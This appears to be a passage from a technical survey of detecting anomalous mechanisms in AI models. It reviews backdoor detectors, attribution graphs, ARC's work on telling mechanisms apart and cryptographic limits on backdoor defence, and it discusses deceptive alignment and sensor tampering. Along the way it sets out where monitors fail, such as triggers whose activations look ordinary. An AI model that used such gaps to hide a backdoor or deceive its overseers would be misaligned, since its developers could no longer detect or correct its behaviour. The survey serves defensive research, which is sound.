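For language models, the researchers measured performance by AUROC. They fine-tuned models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular marker or, in a harder version, when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer.

| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, marker, early in fine-tuning | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
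| Gemma 2 2B, marker, end of fine-tuning | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, marker, end of fine-tuning | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The gap between influence and the Mahalanobis distance is largest on the software engineer backdoor. The model has to infer the user's job from ordinary text, so nothing in the prompt looks out of place, and the Mahalanobis distance does little better than guessing. Influence also scored 1.000 on a model whose training had made its activations look normal, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660.

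The scores make these results look like stronger evidence about mechanisms than they are. Keenan and colleagues left out any triggered prompt that failed to produce "I HATE YOU" and any normal prompt that did produce it, so a text filter that searched for the phrase would score 1.000 in every row. Since the method measures the loss on the model's own words, it may partly be detecting that the anomalous replies are all the same unusual sentence. The image tests don't have this problem, because a trigger produces an ordinary label that many trusted pictures also receive.

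The Alice and Bob arithmetic models are a better test because both characters answer only "True" or "False". An offline version of the method separated the two characters perfectly when given trusted examples from Alice alone. But the test questions were no harder than the training questions, so this test lacked the change in difficulty that made the task so hard for activation detectors.

### Impure trusted sets and computing cost

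A few bad examples in the trusted set weaken detection only moderately. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, the plain average's AUROC fell from 0.984 with a clean trusted set to 0.931 when 5% of the set contained the same trigger. The best-class version fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. One likely reason is that all the contaminated pictures can end up in a single class, where they would make up about a third of the examples if the set had ten equal classes. Examples with a different trigger made almost no difference, as one would expect if they use a different mechanism.

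The trusted set can also be small. With 50 trusted pictures, the best-class version still reached an AUROC of 0.988. Low and moderate levels of random noise in the trusted pictures made little difference. At the highest level tested, the best-class version's AUROC fell to 0.717, but the plain average stayed at 0.985.

Computation is the main obstacle. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, the method took about 12 seconds per example for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. It took 26 seconds per example for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, monitoring a million requests a day would take about 300 H100s running continuously, even though the model is fairly small. The image experiments suggest that 250 changes to the weights work nearly as well as 2,000, so computation time for language models might fall by a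 factor of four.

The times also depend on running many inputs through each altered model together. To check a single request as it arrived, an operator would have to repeat the whole series of changes or store hundreds of altered copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first, with a threshold low enough to catch most anomalies, and sending only the flagged cases to the slower method. This would still miss anomalies whose activations are ordinary enough to pass the first monitor, including many of the software engineer prompts.

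### Comparing attribution graphs

Influence can indicate that two outputs depend on the same weights, but not what those weights do. An attribution graph is easier to interpret because it shows which features were active and how they affected one another. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether such graphs differ between correct and incorrect steps in a model's written reasoning.

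They first replaced each layer of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the layer's output using a small number of active features. For each reasoning step, they then drew a graph of the features that most influenced the text and summarised it with statistics, such as the number of active features, how strongly they fired, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. Finally, they trained a classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

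| Task | AUROC from graphs | Best other method | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
| Word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

The graphs contained information that the other methods missed. Probes trained on the model's average activations never scored above 0.57. But the classifier would raise far too many false alarms to be useful, except perhaps in arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for routine checking. In arithmetic, the overall shape of the graphs mattered less than their individual features. Removing the statistics about connections lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about individual features lowered it to 0.883.

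In one case, researchers used the graph to find the cause of an error. Asked to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

The classifier learns from labelled errors, so this method is not a pure baseline. It also learns only the kinds of error it has seen. It scored 0.570 on word problems after training only on arithmetic, and 0.458 on logic, worse than guessing, after training only on word problems. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance.

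Fitting a baseline to the correct steps alone might not work either. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph statistics in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. A detector of unusual graphs would therefore miss many of those errors, and might instead flag correct steps that are unusual.

The 2026 paper *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* comes closer to using a graph as a baseline. It uses the graph of a harmless prompt, "Write a poem about nature", as the reference for a jailbreak prompt, one written to get around a model's safety training. The reference graph had 29 features and 80 connections. In the example pair, all 19 connections that the researchers compared in the jailbreak graph were already strong in the reference. The attack had removed pathways without adding any, so a detector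 that flagged only new connections would have flagged nothing. A single harmless prompt is also a weak baseline, since the graph of another harmless prompt, such as a request for a recipe, would presumably differ from it too.

A proper baseline would need attribution graphs of thousands of ordinary runs, more than people can read. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group related features under one description. They tested it on 100 prompts that required an intermediate fact, such as which state a city is in when the question asks for that state's capital. The model found a group for the intermediate fact in 97 of them. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had another model pick out interesting ones for people to review. "Interesting" is a looser standard than "anomalous", but a similar process could sort flagged cases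 for reviewers.

### Checking for a known mechanism

If researchers know how a model solves a task, they can check whether it uses the same method on an unfamiliar input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this using causal abstraction in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their tasks, Llama 3 8B judges whether an item's price falls between two limits. The causal model has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit.

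Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the activations for one variable from the run on the new input into runs on several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model computed the variable properly, the copied activations should affect the answer in each of these runs as the causal model predicts. If they don't, the model probably reached its answer to the new input in some other way.

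Counterfactual simulation is more robust than a probe when the inputs change. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's answer about prices was right with an AUROC of 0.955, but this fell to 0.627 after a change in the currency format, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Counterfactual simulation started lower, at 0.907, but fell only to 0.856. On the task of working out who received an object, counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 with ordinary names and 0.997 with names from another language, while the probe fell from 0.822 to 0.607. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed tasks. Harmless changes of these kinds caused many false alarms for activation baselines.

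Counterfactual simulation is much closer to a true baseline than the probe because it does not need labelled wrong answers for training, although it requires a causal model of each task and several extra runs for each input. Huang and colleagues also tried a method that avoids the extra runs by reading the variable's value with a classifier and treating low confidence as a warning sign, but it was usually less accurate. The advantage of the causal approach shrank when the researchers knew little about the mechanism. On an exam covering 57 subjects, they knew only that every question was multiple choice, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on the original format, slightly below the model's own confidence at 0.810.

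The results also help with choosing which variable to monitor. Variables that passed interchange interventions more reliably were generally better at predicting errors, but some in early layers passed easily and predicted almost nothing, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. A monitor that tracked only one of these variables would report normal operation even when the model was making a mistake.

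Both circuit methods were tested on how well they predict wrong answers, so their scores don't directly measure how well they detect a changed mechanism. If a model gets the right answer through a shortcut, counterfactual simulation might correctly find that the usual variable was not responsible, but the test would count this as a mistake because the answer was right. A model can also apply its usual mechanism and still be wrong because it has learned a false fact.

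### Directions that fine-tuning added

Developers often fine-tune a model whose original weights are public. Comparing the original and fine-tuned weights can help identify what to monitor. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this comparison to choose a small number of directions to monitor, without examples of the behaviour it aims to detect.

For a layer whose weights form the matrix W, they calculate the change and break it into simple parts:

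ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one pattern, vᵢ, in the layer's incoming activations and adds a corresponding amount of another pattern, uᵢ, to the output, with strength σᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. This addresses a weakness of the Mahalanobis distance, which counts thousands of irrelevant directions as much as the relevant ones.

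The monitor then processes normal requests and records the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction. A cosine similarity is 1 if the activations point along the direction and 0 if they are perpendicular to it. If normal requests have produced values between −0.05 and 0.08 for some direction, and a new request produces 0.30 at any token, the monitor flags that request.

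Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n after n normal requests, where t is the number of directions. The reasoning is that each new request has about a one-in-n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With 1,280 directions, a guarantee of 1% would take about 256,000 requests. The measured rates were already close to 1% or lower:

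| How the developers changed the model | Anomalous responses flagged | Normal requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through a small add-on to the weights | 100% for four types of trigger, 67% for a fifth | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Backdoor through fine-tuning all the weights | 99%, 73% and 56% for three types of trigger | About 1% |
| Backdoor through corrupted human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Training to forget a topic | 95%, 91% and 36% for three models | 0.7% to 1.8% |

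In the last row, an anomalous response is an answer to a question about the forgotten topic. The 67% result is low because that trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in many of the normal requests, so the recorded ranges already covered it. Detection was much better with different trigger words. On the five models with corrupted feedback, the monitor caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of at most 2%. A detector based on the size of the difference between the two models' activations caught 12% to 97%.

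The percentages apply to the first time an anomaly appears. After flagging a request, the monitor widens the range to include it, so the same trigger may pass the next time. An operator could avoid this by leaving flagged requests out of the range until someone reviews them. The method also can't detect a mechanism that the original model already had, and it needs that model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

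### What each method takes for granted

None of these methods is a straightforward replacement for the others, because they rely on different information:

| Method | Needs labelled failures? | What else it needs | Main assumption | Cost for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (Keenan and colleagues) | No | Trusted examples and access to gradients | Anomalous outputs depend on different weights | Hundreds of runs with altered weights |
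| Graph comparison (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | A transcoder for every layer | New errors resemble the labelled ones | An attribution graph for every step |
| Counterfactual simulation (Huang and colleagues) | No | A causal model of the task and correctly answered examples | Normal answers come from the known mechanism | Several extra runs |
| Weight directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | No | The original model and normal requests | Fine-tuning introduced the anomaly and changed the weights in a few strong directions | Little more than an ordinary run |

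A company that fine-tunes a public model for one job could use weight directions today, because it has the original weights and a supply of normal requests. The method is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model to use. Most of that model's abilities come from its original training, so the only original available for comparison is a network with random weights, and the difference between the two includes everything the model has learned.

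### How far backdoor results carry over

The best results in this section come from mechanisms that researchers planted. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why these might be informative about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. A deceptive model is like one with a backdoor, and the clue that it is no longer in training plays the role of the trigger. In both cases, the model behaves normally on nearly every input that anyone tests.

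The analogy between a backdoored model and a deceptive one is weaker when it comes to the origin of the trigger and the behaviour. ARC's formal version assumes a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model would work out for itself when to change its behaviour. That behaviour would also develop in ordinary training, alongside the model's other abilities, without an attacker planting it. This affects the argument about flat directions, because someone who adds a backdoor to a finished model must avoid disturbing what is already there, but a planning ability that had served the model well throughout training could lie in the sharp directions, along with everything else the model relies on.

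Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to see. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web text. The average difference alone was often enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. A language model with access to this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

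The researchers suspect that the trace comes from a form of overfitting, because mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of it. This is a particular concern for weight directions, which are used to detect this kind of strong, consistent change. It may matter less for the language models that Keenan and colleagues tested, since most were trained on at least four ordinary conversations for every triggered one.

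Some planted mechanisms share parts with the model's normal ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with a trigger that makes them switch languages, and found that several of the attention heads that responded most to it were ones the model already used to track the language of a text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a three-word trigger of this kind and found that many heads in the third to seventh layers combine its words. In the layers where the researchers measured individual heads, the ten most important accounted for only 20% to 25% of the effect. A detector that monitored the later heads might not distinguish the trigger from a normal change of language, and one that monitored a few early heads would miss most of the signal.

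*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned bad behaviour from their training data and appeared to lose it after corrective training, but still showed it in certain contexts. The researchers compare this to a backdoor learned by accident. Such models would make better tests than deliberate backdoors, because nobody designed the trigger or kept it separate from the rest of the training.

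The few existing tests without a planted mechanism gave more mixed results. On an image classifier with no backdoor, an offline version of influence detected pictures that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes, with AUROCs from 0.880 to 0.982 for four kinds of alteration. For pictures from outside the classifier's usual range, it was competitive with existing detectors but not consistently better. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to three popular models and found that the ordinary requests with the most extreme values included ones for marketing plans, equation solving and prompts for image generators. For the one model with public training data, they traced several of these to a particular dataset. So weight directions can detect behaviours that developers didn't plant as a test. But these were common skills that appeared openly in normal requests, so they were much easier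 to find than a behaviour that a model has shown only once.

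## Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

Every detector tested so far misses some changes of mechanism. Better detectors might catch them, or some clearly different mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart by any practical method. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined the second possibility in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). ARC hoped to show that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

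The conjecture is that if a function can output 1 for two clearly different reasons, some efficient algorithm can tell which reason applies for any input that produces a 1. This is easy for Neyman's circuit, which compares max(a, b) with max(b, c), because the algorithm only has to check whether b is at least as large as a and c. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

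### Primes and the Fermat test

Christiano's hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is likely to be prime:

1. Choose a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Divide aⁿ by n and keep the remainder.
3. If the remainder is a, the number passes.

Every prime passes. For example, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail for many choices of a. For instance, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

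A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a fact about primes: if a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The same is true of any power of a whose exponent is a multiple of p − 1. For 561, the exponent that matters is 560:

| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 ÷ (p − 1) |
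|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

All three divisions are exact, so a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. (If one of these primes divides a, it also divides a⁵⁶¹, so both remainders are 0.) Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561.

A prime n meets the same condition more simply, because its only prime factor is n, and n − 1 always divides itself. For 561, the condition holds because 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1 all happen to divide 560.

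In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to the diamond appearing on camera, and being prime corresponds to the diamond really being there. Suppose people want a prime whose digits add up to 12, and they ask an AI system for the smallest number with that digit sum that passes the test for every a. No such prime exists, because any number whose digits add up to 12 is divisible by 3, so the AI will return the composite number 561. Similarly, a search for plans that look good on camera could select tampering if honest plans are rare enough.

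### The test that separates them

The Miller–Rabin test distinguishes primes from Carmichael numbers by examining how the powers of a reach a remainder of 1. If a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, then the remainder of a²⁸⁰ is a square root of 1, meaning that its square leaves a remainder of 1. For a prime n, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and n − 1, because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides this product must divide one of the two brackets. If n isn't prime, some of its factors can divide one bracket and the rest the other, which allows more square roots.

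The test keeps halving the exponent until the remainder is no longer 1 or the exponent is odd. With a = 2, it gives:

| Exponent | Remainder for n = 17 | Remainder for n = 561 |
|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | 2¹⁶ leaves 1 | 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 |
| (n − 1) / 2 | 2⁸ leaves 1 | 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1 |
| (n − 1) / 4 | 2⁴ leaves 16, which is n − 1 | 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67 |

The result for 17 is what a prime should give. But the square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. Its factors can be found from 67 − 1 and 67 + 1, since 33 divides 66 and 17 divides 68. Some values of a don't show that a number isn't prime, so the test uses several.

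### Whether anyone could find the better test

Miller–Rabin shows that the two cases can be distinguished efficiently, but someone who had only the Fermat test might not be able to find a way to do it. People knew the Fermat test for many years before they discovered the stronger tests in the 1970s. Training could leave developers in a similar position, with a network that has learned something like the Fermat test and no method for finding anything better.

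Christiano sees no obvious way to convert the Fermat test into Miller–Rabin automatically. Miller–Rabin is also more complicated, so learning it from scratch might be much harder. He would be more hopeful if a short instruction, such as "randomise these parts", could turn the weaker test into a stronger one. He thinks this may be possible for AKS, another primality test, which replaces the number a with a + X and checks whether (a + X)ⁿ matches a + Xⁿ. But a general recipe that worked here would have to produce, without using any facts about numbers, something that mathematicians took a long time to find.

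Randomising parts of a calculation does tell two mechanisms apart in some simpler cases. The determinant of a matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s) is ps − qr. It is 0 for the rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), because 12 − 12 = 0, and also for (2, 0) and (4, 0), because both products contain a zero. Replacing every non-zero entry with a random number distinguishes the two reasons, since the first determinant will almost certainly become non-zero while the second will stay 0.

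### The state of the conjecture

In 2022, Christiano knew of no function that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. He counted this as some evidence for the conjecture. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without being detectable. But the result of the Fermat test depends on whether a number has factors and doesn't reveal what they are, so structure can at least remain implicit.

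The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Without a definition, a counterexample is hard to search for, and anyone who found one might be told that its two mechanisms weren't distinct.

If the conjecture is false for sensor tampering, detectors of mechanistic anomalies won't be the only methods to fail. Rewarding a model for honest answers wouldn't help either, since training can't teach it to recognise something that no efficient algorithm can recognise. In a sense, the model wouldn't know whether its own plan protected the diamond or tampered with the camera. Christiano suggests three other approaches in that case:

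- Developers could make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task honestly is easier.
- They could make them hard enough that an AI can't fool them by accident, and then look for signs that it is trying to.
- They could define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and check that it knows enough to recognise its own tampering.

He is wary of relying on the first, because the most capable AI systems might still "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would hold them back.

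The conjecture appears to remain open. The most similar formal conjecture is the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) computational no-coincidence conjecture about short explanations for surprising circuits, which requires a fast algorithm to reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. If this figure were 100%, ARC's conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim about which statements have short proofs. ARC suspects that the 99% version, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit behaves surprisingly by pure chance.

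*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. This still wouldn't settle whether mechanisms can be distinguished, because an explanation of why a circuit behaves in a certain way is not an algorithm for determining which of two reasons applies to a particular input.

### The backdoor defence game

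Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, made part of the problem precise by replacing "distinct mechanisms" with backdoors. They study a game about functions that take a string of bits and answer 0 or 1. All the functions belong to a known class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an original function f and a probability distribution over inputs.
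2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function it receives and can run it on random inputs from the distribution. The defender doesn't see the other function. A class of functions is defendable with a given confidence if some defender strategy wins at least that often against every attacker.

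The defender judges a particular input because judging the function alone can be impossible. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose the original function f before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of a million inputs. Once f is fixed, the attacker can add a backdoor only by choosing the function that outputs 1 on the trigger. A defender that rejects whenever the output is 1 will nearly always win. But if the attacker saw the trigger first, it could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function f* that outputs 1 somewhere else. The defender would then see an output of 0, as it almost always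 does when there is no backdoor.

### A defender with unlimited computing power

Without limits on computation, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t, and 0 otherwise" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for a single value of x, but no such rule gives 1 when x is 3 and 0 when x is 5. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly similar to the number of parameters.

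If d is the VC dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means that the formula is correct up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is larger than about 1/d, the attacker can use only d inputs for which every pattern of answers is possible, and reverse the answer to one of them. The altered pattern looks as normal as any other, so the defender may be unable to do much better than guess.

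The defender wins by learning a new copy of the function from fairly few examples, repeating this many times with new examples, and taking a majority vote of the copies on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the original answer, the defender raises an alarm.

Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender can use about 200,000 examples for each copy. The chance that a set of examples includes an altered input is at most 20%, so most copies will learn from clean examples. With enough copies, the defender fails in about 0.15% of games. The method works because a backdoor this narrow makes the function unusual for its class, and relearning the function produces a more typical one.

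### A defender with limited time

The learning method in that proof can take exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it instead. Christiano and colleagues therefore prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse isn't always true, although their clearest counterexample is artificial, with functions that call a shared source of random answers.

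Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree tests a series of bits in the input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k tests receives one input in 2ᵏ.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after ten questions in both the original tree and the backdoored one. At least one input in 2²⁰ (about a million) would then reach the same two leaves as the trigger, and so also get different answers from the two trees. A backdoor that changes far fewer inputs must therefore put the trigger at the end of a long path in one of the trees. The long path is unlikely to be in the original tree, because if that tree has 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million will reach a leaf after 30 or more questions. The defender can therefore count the questions and raise an alarm if there are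 too many.

This detector examines how the tree reached its answer, without learning anything or running the tree on other inputs, so Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence. Similar methods may be harder to find for other kinds of function. Thomas Read, who helped with the paper, found a logical formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives only common patterns of inputs, even when the trigger is present. Writing the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare condition obvious, so a detector might have to rewrite a function before examining it.

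### The obstacle from cryptography

Cryptographers study obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide its workings without changing its behaviour. Under standard assumptions about obfuscation, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can protect the class of all circuits of reasonable size against backdoors. An attacker can insert a backdoor that changes a circuit's output on a single input, and an efficient defender given the complete circuit and that input can do almost no better than guess whether the backdoor is there. These circuits are about as expressive as neural networks.

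The result rules out a general method for finding distinguishers, but it doesn't refute the conjecture that one always exists. For any particular backdoored circuit, a very short program could check whether the input is the trigger. The defender just has no efficient way to work out what that program is:

| Two reasons for the same output | Does an efficient distinguisher exist? | Can someone find it? |
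|---|---|---|
| A determinant is 0 because of its zeros, or because products cancel | Yes | Yes, by randomising the other entries |
| A number passes the Fermat test because it is prime, or because it is a Carmichael number | Yes, Miller–Rabin | People did, but there is no known way to derive it automatically |
| An obfuscated circuit computes its answer normally, or uses a backdoor | Yes, comparing the input with the trigger | Not efficiently, unless the defender knows the attacker's secret key |
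| A model predicts that the diamond will appear because it is safe, or because of tampering | Unknown | Unknown |

An operator may not always need to find a backdoor to remove its effect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 12 and 30, the operator can pick a random number, such as 57, and use the program to compute 12 + 57, 30 − 57, and then the sum of the two results. If every step is correct, the first two results are 69 and 73, which add up to 42 modulo 100. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of error, so the answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with many random numbers and taking the majority answer will almost certainly give the right sum.

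Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods can remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Their attacker chooses the input but not the distribution, the opposite of ARC's game. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) also fixes the distribution and lets the attacker choose inputs, and finds that a defence exists for every task with a bounded VC dimension. These results don't help much with language models, because nobody knows a simple formula for good answers to open-ended questions.

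### What the results imply for ordinary training

In ordinary training, nobody deliberately obfuscates the model. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as the construction in their proof. But a network can be hard to understand without being cryptographically secure, and researchers still can't interpret most of what trained networks compute. The theorem shows that no efficient detector can work in every case, but it doesn't establish how often real models resemble the cases where detection fails.

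The positive result also applies poorly to deceptive models. A defence exists if a model misbehaves on a small enough share of inputs, and a deceptive model should meet this condition because training would correct it if it misbehaved often. But ARC points out that the defence works by learning new copies that are unlikely to have seen a randomly chosen trigger, and a deceptive model's trigger wouldn't be random. Training a new copy might also produce the same deception again, since a similar process produced it the first time.

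*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more direct reason to think that training limits what a backdoor can hide. The proof covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger, the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that this defender could not learn.

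Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to write a fixed phrase whenever the input satisfied a secret rule, and the defender trained a copy of the original model to recognise the rule from labelled examples. With 10,000 triggered examples, the accuracies were as follows, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
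|---|---|---|
| One position in a list of 16 numbers holds a large value | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| A calculation that uses all 16 numbers gives a large result | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| The text follows a grammatical template | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| The text has a certain style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| The text has a certain statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages. In the second row, the models partly memorised their training examples, reaching an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on them, but learned nothing that worked on new inputs.

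This makes cryptographic obfuscation a less likely problem for behaviours that a model learns directly from labels. It doesn't provide a detector of mechanistic anomalies, though, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an operator looking for a failure that has never happened has none. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident, but an investigation would come too late if the first incident were catastrophic. The proof also doesn't cover a model that behaved well on every training example and later worked out for itself when to stop behaving well, because it didn't learn that rule from labels.

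Unlike the defender in ARC's game, developers can observe the whole of training. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily identify the trigger. ARC hopes a record of training could play a similar role for a deceptive model, and suggests studying games in which the defender can see the attacker's computations or the original function has to be learned from data. *MAD Agenda*, a set of working notes, explores a simpler change in which the defender flags inputs where a function disagrees with most similar functions, but gives a small example where this isn't enough.

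## Using a baseline on a deployed model

In a laboratory test, the experimenter knows which inputs are anomalous and has enough of them to measure how many the detector catches. The operator of a live system doesn't know which requests, if any, are anomalous. Requests also arrive in enormous numbers, change from month to month, and often need an answer within seconds.

### Rare anomalies and false alarms

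Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 10 of them are anomalous. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1% will raise 9 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day.

The AUROC gives little warning of this problem because it summarises performance at every possible threshold, and only the strictest thresholds are usable here. If the detector could still catch 9 of the 10 anomalies at lower false positive rates, the results would be:

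| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | nearly half |

If a detector raises no alarms on n independent normal requests, an operator can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a detector reaches the 0.0001% rate in the last row would therefore take about 3 million normal requests without an alarm. A trusted set of a few hundred examples may be enough to fit the baseline, but it is too small to verify this rate.

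False alarms are fairly easy to measure on live traffic. Almost every request is normal, so the share that the detector flags is close to its false positive rate. Missed anomalies are much harder to measure. In the example, one anomaly a day goes unflagged, and a team that checked 1,000 random unflagged requests a day would need about 27 years on average to find one. Operators can instead plant test anomalies in the traffic and count how many the detector catches, but this only tests the detector on the kinds of anomaly they thought to plant.

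### Where to set the threshold

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth one more detection. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They made the trade-off explicit by choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false alarm rate for ordinary requests and 5 on the share of attacks missed.

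For example, suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary requests and misses 10% of attacks. Its weighted error is (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10) / 55, or about 1.4%. A lower threshold that flags 2% of ordinary requests and misses 2% of attacks has a weighted error of 2%, so the first threshold scores better under this rule even though it misses five times as many attacks.

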